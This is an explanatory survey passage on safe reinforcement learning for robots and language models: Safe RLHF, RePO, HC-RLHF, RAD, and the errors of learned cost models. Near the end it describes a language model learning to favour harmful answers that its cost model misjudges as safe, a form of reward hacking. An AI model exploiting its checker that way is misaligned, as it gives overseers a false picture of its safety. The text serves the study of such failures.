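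A method can make failure as rare as possible without requiring a fixed level. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, separate the agent's decisions into a regular control, which pursues the task, and an emergency control, which keeps the system in a safe set. The emergency control maximizes the long-run rate of survival, assuming that the regular control acts in the worst possible way. If the chance of staying safe is 99.99% per step, 90% of runs survive 1,000 steps, while at 99.9% only 37% do. Policies can be ranked by their survival rate even when none is perfectly safe. Lin and colleagues nevertheless assume that some emergency control meets the safety requirement, and their convergence proof covers only tasks with few enough states to list.

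The choice among these rules depends partly on how much reward is worth giving up for safety. Wachi and colleagues advise matching the rule to the level of safety the application needs. For the drone, that could be a limit on the probability of a crash, set slightly above the level that wind makes unavoidable. But checking a small limit takes a lot of data. If a policy crashes in 0.1% of flights, an estimate based on 20 crashes takes about 20,000 flights.

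### Measuring long stretches of cost

All these rules start from the total cost of a run, which doesn't show how the cost built up. A robot that spends 20 steps in a row inside a danger zone has the same total as one that touches the edge 20 times and backs off. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) propose a measure that distinguishes the two cases, called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It divides the length of the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run by the length of the run. The highest result in each batch of runs is then averaged over a third of training. The average can also be limited to the highest of these results, to focus on the worst behaviour.

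In their illustration, two paths have similar total costs, but the longest unsafe stretch is eight steps in one and three in the other. They tested the measure on tasks of up to 50 steps in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle. On the hardest version, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate over training, 0.11, but in the last third of training EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, or about 10 and 25 unsafe steps in a row. If anything, the comparison was unfavourable to CPO, because its batches contained ten runs and WCSAC's contained one, and the highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value.

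Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely. But after training, CPO's policy had an average cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had a cost near zero. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training because it took a short route straight through the forbidden zone, at a cost of 9 per run. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with expected cost. They used three seeds per task. EMCC is so far only a way to evaluate training, although they plan to build an objective from it. It suits harms that grow with exposure, such as heat or speeding, but it gives a collision that wrecks a robot in a single step no more weight than a brush against the edge of a zone.

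## Safe RLHF: an expected-cost limit for a language model

A limit on expected cost can also apply to a language model, which is a policy because it writes a response one token at a time. The state is the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a run is one complete response. Harm in text can't be counted automatically, as collisions in a simulator can, so the cost has to come from human judgement. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to predict that judgement and limits the network's average output.

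### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. But people want responses to be both helpful and harmless. If a user asks how to break into a house, detailed instructions are more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, so a single preference between them has to combine both criteria.

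Dai and colleagues collected the two judgements separately. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Their agreement rate was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. A follow-up dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), also separates the two judgements.

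The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and also from the safety labels:

P(first response ranked more harmful) = σ(C(x,y) − C(x,y′))

P(response labelled harmful) = σ(C(x,y))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of a harmful label and a cost of −2 to a 12% chance, so zero is the boundary between safe and harmful.

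### The objective and the three rounds

Dai and colleagues first wrote down a strict goal, that every response to every prompt should have a cost of at most 0. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximize E[R(x,y)] subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ d

Safe RLHF writes the limit as −d and enforces it with a Lagrangian method, whose multiplier is adjusted using a moving average of the cost model's outputs. A KL divergence penalty keeps the language model close to its version at the start of the round.

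Training began with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and went through three rounds. In each round, crowdworkers judged responses from the latest model, researchers trained new reward and cost models on these judgements, and reinforcement learning produced the next model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the data. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. Because each round had its own cost model and mix of prompts, a limit of −3 did not mean exactly the same thing in the second and third rounds.

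On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also compared the final model with the original. The final model's Elo score, a rating based on wins in these comparisons, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons, respectively. These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new prompts and labels, so they do not measure the effect of the constraint alone.

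A test with fixed penalties comes closer to isolating it. Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. An adaptive multiplier can be large while the model is still harmful and shrink later, which no fixed weight can do. However, they tested no weights between 2 and 5, and they compared win rates instead of checking which models met the limit.

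### How safe answers offset harmful ones

The average in Safe RLHF covers both the prompts in the training set and the responses the model might give to each. Costs can also be negative, so Markov's inequality does not apply, and a limit on the average places no bound on the share of harmful responses. The table shows two models that each answer the same four prompts:

| Prompt | Cost, model A | Cost, model B |
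|---|---|---|
| How do I bake bread? | −9 | −3 |
| Summarize this article | −8 | −2 |
| How do I treat a small burn? | −7 | −2 |
| How do I get into my neighbour's email? | +12 | −1 |
| Average | −3 | −2 |

With a limit of −3, model A is feasible and model B is not, although only model A gives a harmful answer. With a limit of 0, both are feasible, and the one with more reward is better. Lowering the limit therefore does not reliably remove the harmful answer, because a model can also meet a lower limit by giving safe answers that score even lower.

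Those extra points below zero add little safety. The average cost stays the same if one response moves from −3 to −9 and another moves from −3 to +3. But according to the cost model's probabilities, the first change lowers the chance of a harmful label from 5% to almost nothing, while the second raises it from 5% to 95%. Ray and colleagues had argued that constraints suit safety because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, but the cost in Safe RLHF does not saturate at zero.

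The result also depends on the mix of prompts. Model A's three safe answers have an average cost of −8, so the model meets a limit of 0 as long as prompts like the fourth make up no more than 40% of the total. If a group of users sends only such prompts, the average cost for that group is 12.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". They started training from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on expected cost did not make the model safer, because it already met that limit.

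### Penalizing each harmful response

Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost of each response with its positive part:

maximize E[ R(x,y) − λ × max(0, C(x,y)) ]

Model A now has an average violation of 3, because its harmful answer counts as 12 and the other three count as 0. Model B's average is 0. In each batch, safe responses train the model only to be helpful, while unsafe responses train it on a combination of reward and cost. The weight λ grows with the average violation, up to a maximum, and never falls.

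Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to requiring a cost of at most 0 for every response, if λ can grow without bound. The implementation has a maximum, and a language model ordinarily gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so in practice RePO makes violations rarer without ruling them out. It improved on Safe RLHF for both models tested:

| Model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
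|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, low-cost responses compensated for unsafe ones. The average cost was almost 7 below zero, even though the cost model rated 23% of the responses as unsafe.

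The cost model also supplied the training signal, so its ratings are not an independent measure of safety. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses as safe, partly because it rated responses to a different set of prompts, but it ranked the methods in the same order.

### Testing the limit with high confidence

Even a limit on the average cost can be exceeded if training relies on noisy estimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) keeps the expected-cost limit and adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then trains the model under a stricter constraint, requiring the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay under the limit. Finally, it measures the cost on the unused prompts and computes an upper confidence bound on the average. If the bound is above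 the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the test uses 4,000 prompts, costs have a standard deviation of 10, and the designer accepts at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The standard error is 0.16, so the measured average must be at least 0.2 below the limit. The 10% bound assumes that the measured average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

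In 30 trials with a small model and an accepted risk of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. That result fits the theorem, but a true failure rate of 9.5% would also produce no failures in 30 trials 5% of the time. Every candidate passed its test, so the trials are no evidence that the test can catch a bad model. In another experiment, with one trial for each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts for harmlessness and rated HC-RLHF better on 46, Safe RLHF better on 29, and the other 25 as ties.

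The test does not prevent compensation, since model A would pass it with enough prompts. The limit itself is also a problem, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Comparisons determine only differences in cost, so adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well and could turn a pass into a fail. A confidence bound on this cost is precise, but the cost is only loosely related to harm.

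### Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, addresses the high-cost tail by comparing the new model's whole cost distribution with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Its method, RAD, sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest and compares them at matching positions, such as the median or the worst 5%. It requires the sum of the improvements, weighted as the designer chooses, to reach a set amount. Putting all the weight on the worst positions targets CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes.

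With equal weights, this constraint can be weaker than a limit on the average cost, because it counts improvements but ignores positions that get worse. Suppose four responses have costs of −5, −5, 5 and 5 before training and −45, −5, 5 and 15 afterwards. The safest position improves by 40, which averages to 10 across the four positions and meets the requirement of 10 used in the experiments. But the worst response has become more harmful, and the average cost has fallen by only 7.5. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee holds only if no position gets worse, and reports that any worsening typically shrinks towards zero as training converges.

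The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and three random seeds. The cost model judged the share of safe responses, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training:

| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | 11.5% / 20.4% / 68.1% |
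| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weight near one position | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |

Only the versions that emphasize the tail across a range of positions produced more safe responses than Safe RLHF. The version with CVaR weights had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but fewer unsafe responses, so a lower average cost does not always mean less harm. The CVaR version was also less helpful, as scored by the reward model, while the version with exponential weights was about as helpful as Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's lead is smaller than the variation between seeds.

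Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a tail limit to ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers instead of from rewards. Such training can undo earlier safety training. They measure how much less likely the model becomes to give each of 5,000 known safe answers, and allow this drop to exceed a threshold for at most 5% of them. The threshold is a drop of 0.1 in the logarithm of an answer's probability, which makes the answer about 10% less likely.

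A count of violations has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth upper bound. At their settings, this bound simplifies to 10 × max(0, z), and the constraint becomes

average of max(0, z) ≤ 0.005

By Markov's inequality, at most 0.005/0.1 = 5% of the answers can then exceed the threshold. The limit is still on an average, but, as in RePO, answers that improve count as zero, so they cannot offset those that get worse.

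Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen 3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned one of three tasks from 1,000 examples, half of which were harmful. They report that their method consistently outperformed seven earlier defences. Its guarantee assumes exact gradients, which small random batches do not provide. The guarantee also covers only the 5,000 listed answers, not new prompts.

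### Other changes to the training

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply a fixed penalty weight only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that this excess is at most ε if the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε, or twice that if rewards can be negative. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 10, a weight of 1,000 guarantees an excess of at most 0.01. In practice, they use a moderate weight and do not calculate the bound. Human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons.

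Their cost model may matter more than the penalty. It is a classifier whose output lies between 0 and 1, so very safe answers cannot offset unsafe ones with large negative costs. Markov's inequality applies again, so with an expected-cost limit of 0.05, at most 10% of responses can have a cost of 0.5 or more.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a newer and widely used training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and divides their scores by the standard deviation within the group. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026) point out in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that if the score already combines reward and costs, raising one multiplier changes this standard deviation, and therefore the weights of the reward and the other costs. If a reward and a cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 reduces the reward's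 weight from 0.71 to 0.32. With several limits, raising the multiplier for one cost weakens the enforcement of the others. Their version of GRPO removes this effect, and it stayed closer to its limits in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

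### Does a constraint only move the problem?

All these methods depend on a cost that reflects real harm, so they face the objection that constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around". Ray and colleagues replied, and Achiam repeats in his thesis, that people can train cost functions from human judgements and that a learned cost may carry over to new tasks. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that separating what an agent should do from what it should not do makes safety requirements easier to learn, since doing so builds in some knowledge of the problem.

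Safe RLHF partly tests this reply, since it learns its cost from human judgements. Asking crowdworkers about helpfulness and harmlessness separately raised their agreement by 5 to 7 percentage points. When Dai and colleagues repeated the first round with a single overall preference, the model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Both results support the claim that separation helps. There is less evidence on transfer, although models trained with Safe RLHF did well on HarmBench prompts outside their training data.

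The objection still holds in one respect, because a constraint adds no knowledge of what is harmful. That knowledge has to come from the 14 categories, the crowdworkers and the choice of prompts. Harm outside the categories has no cost. The labels also covered single exchanges, so they would miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that simulated costs cannot reveal a real hazard that the simulator's designers left out.

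### What an error in the cost model does to a guarantee

Every guarantee in this line of work concerns the cost model's output. The average true cost differs from it by the average error:

average true cost = average predicted cost + average error

If the cost model underestimates harm by 4 on average, a language model whose average predicted cost exactly meets a limit of −3 has a true average cost of +1. A confidence test such as the one in HC-RLHF would not detect this, because using more prompts only improves the estimate of the predicted cost.

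The cost model's error matters on the trained language model's responses, where it can be much larger than on ordinary test data. Suppose all harmful answers to some prompt have a true cost of 5, and the cost model predicts this correctly for 98% of them but predicts −5 for the other 2%. Its average error on these answers is 0.2. Training favours helpful answers with a low predicted cost, so the language model can learn to give only the misjudged ones, which raises the average error to 10. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the same effect in agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The KL penalty limits how far training can shift the language model towards such answers, and the new labels that Safe RLHF collects in each round can correct some of the cost model's errors.

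In the worst case, the error also makes the multiplier ineffective. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a cost limit of 0 and two actions. The reward and cost are both 0 for the safe action and both 1 for the unsafe one. The cost model's data contained no example of the harm, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions, and the agent chooses the unsafe one. Even if the multiplier responds to the real cost and keeps rising, it is multiplied by a predicted cost of 0, so the agent's behaviour never changes. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier responds to the cost model's output, so it would not rise.

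Cost models can also rate safe answers as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues show that Safe RLHF's cost model made this mistake with a reply that advised calling a locksmith and a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". They attribute the errors to words such as "lock" and "dangerous". Penalizing these replies would teach a model to avoid harmless topics.

They also blame the rankings. Six responses to a prompt give 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so they think the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero. This argument does not fit the training loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison, so six responses give 30 label terms. With those weights, rankings that agree with the labels cannot push a safe answer's cost above zero in a model flexible enough to fit them,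 so the misjudged examples need another explanation.

The cost models in Safe RLHF predicted the safety label correctly for 95.6% of test responses in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Human labelers judged 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful. The cost model could not have established this share, because its error rate of about 15% is several times larger. People can check any model trained this way by labeling a random sample of its responses. If they find no harmful response among 300, the true share is below 1% with about 95% confidence, assuming that they recognize harmful responses and that the sampled prompts resemble those of real users.
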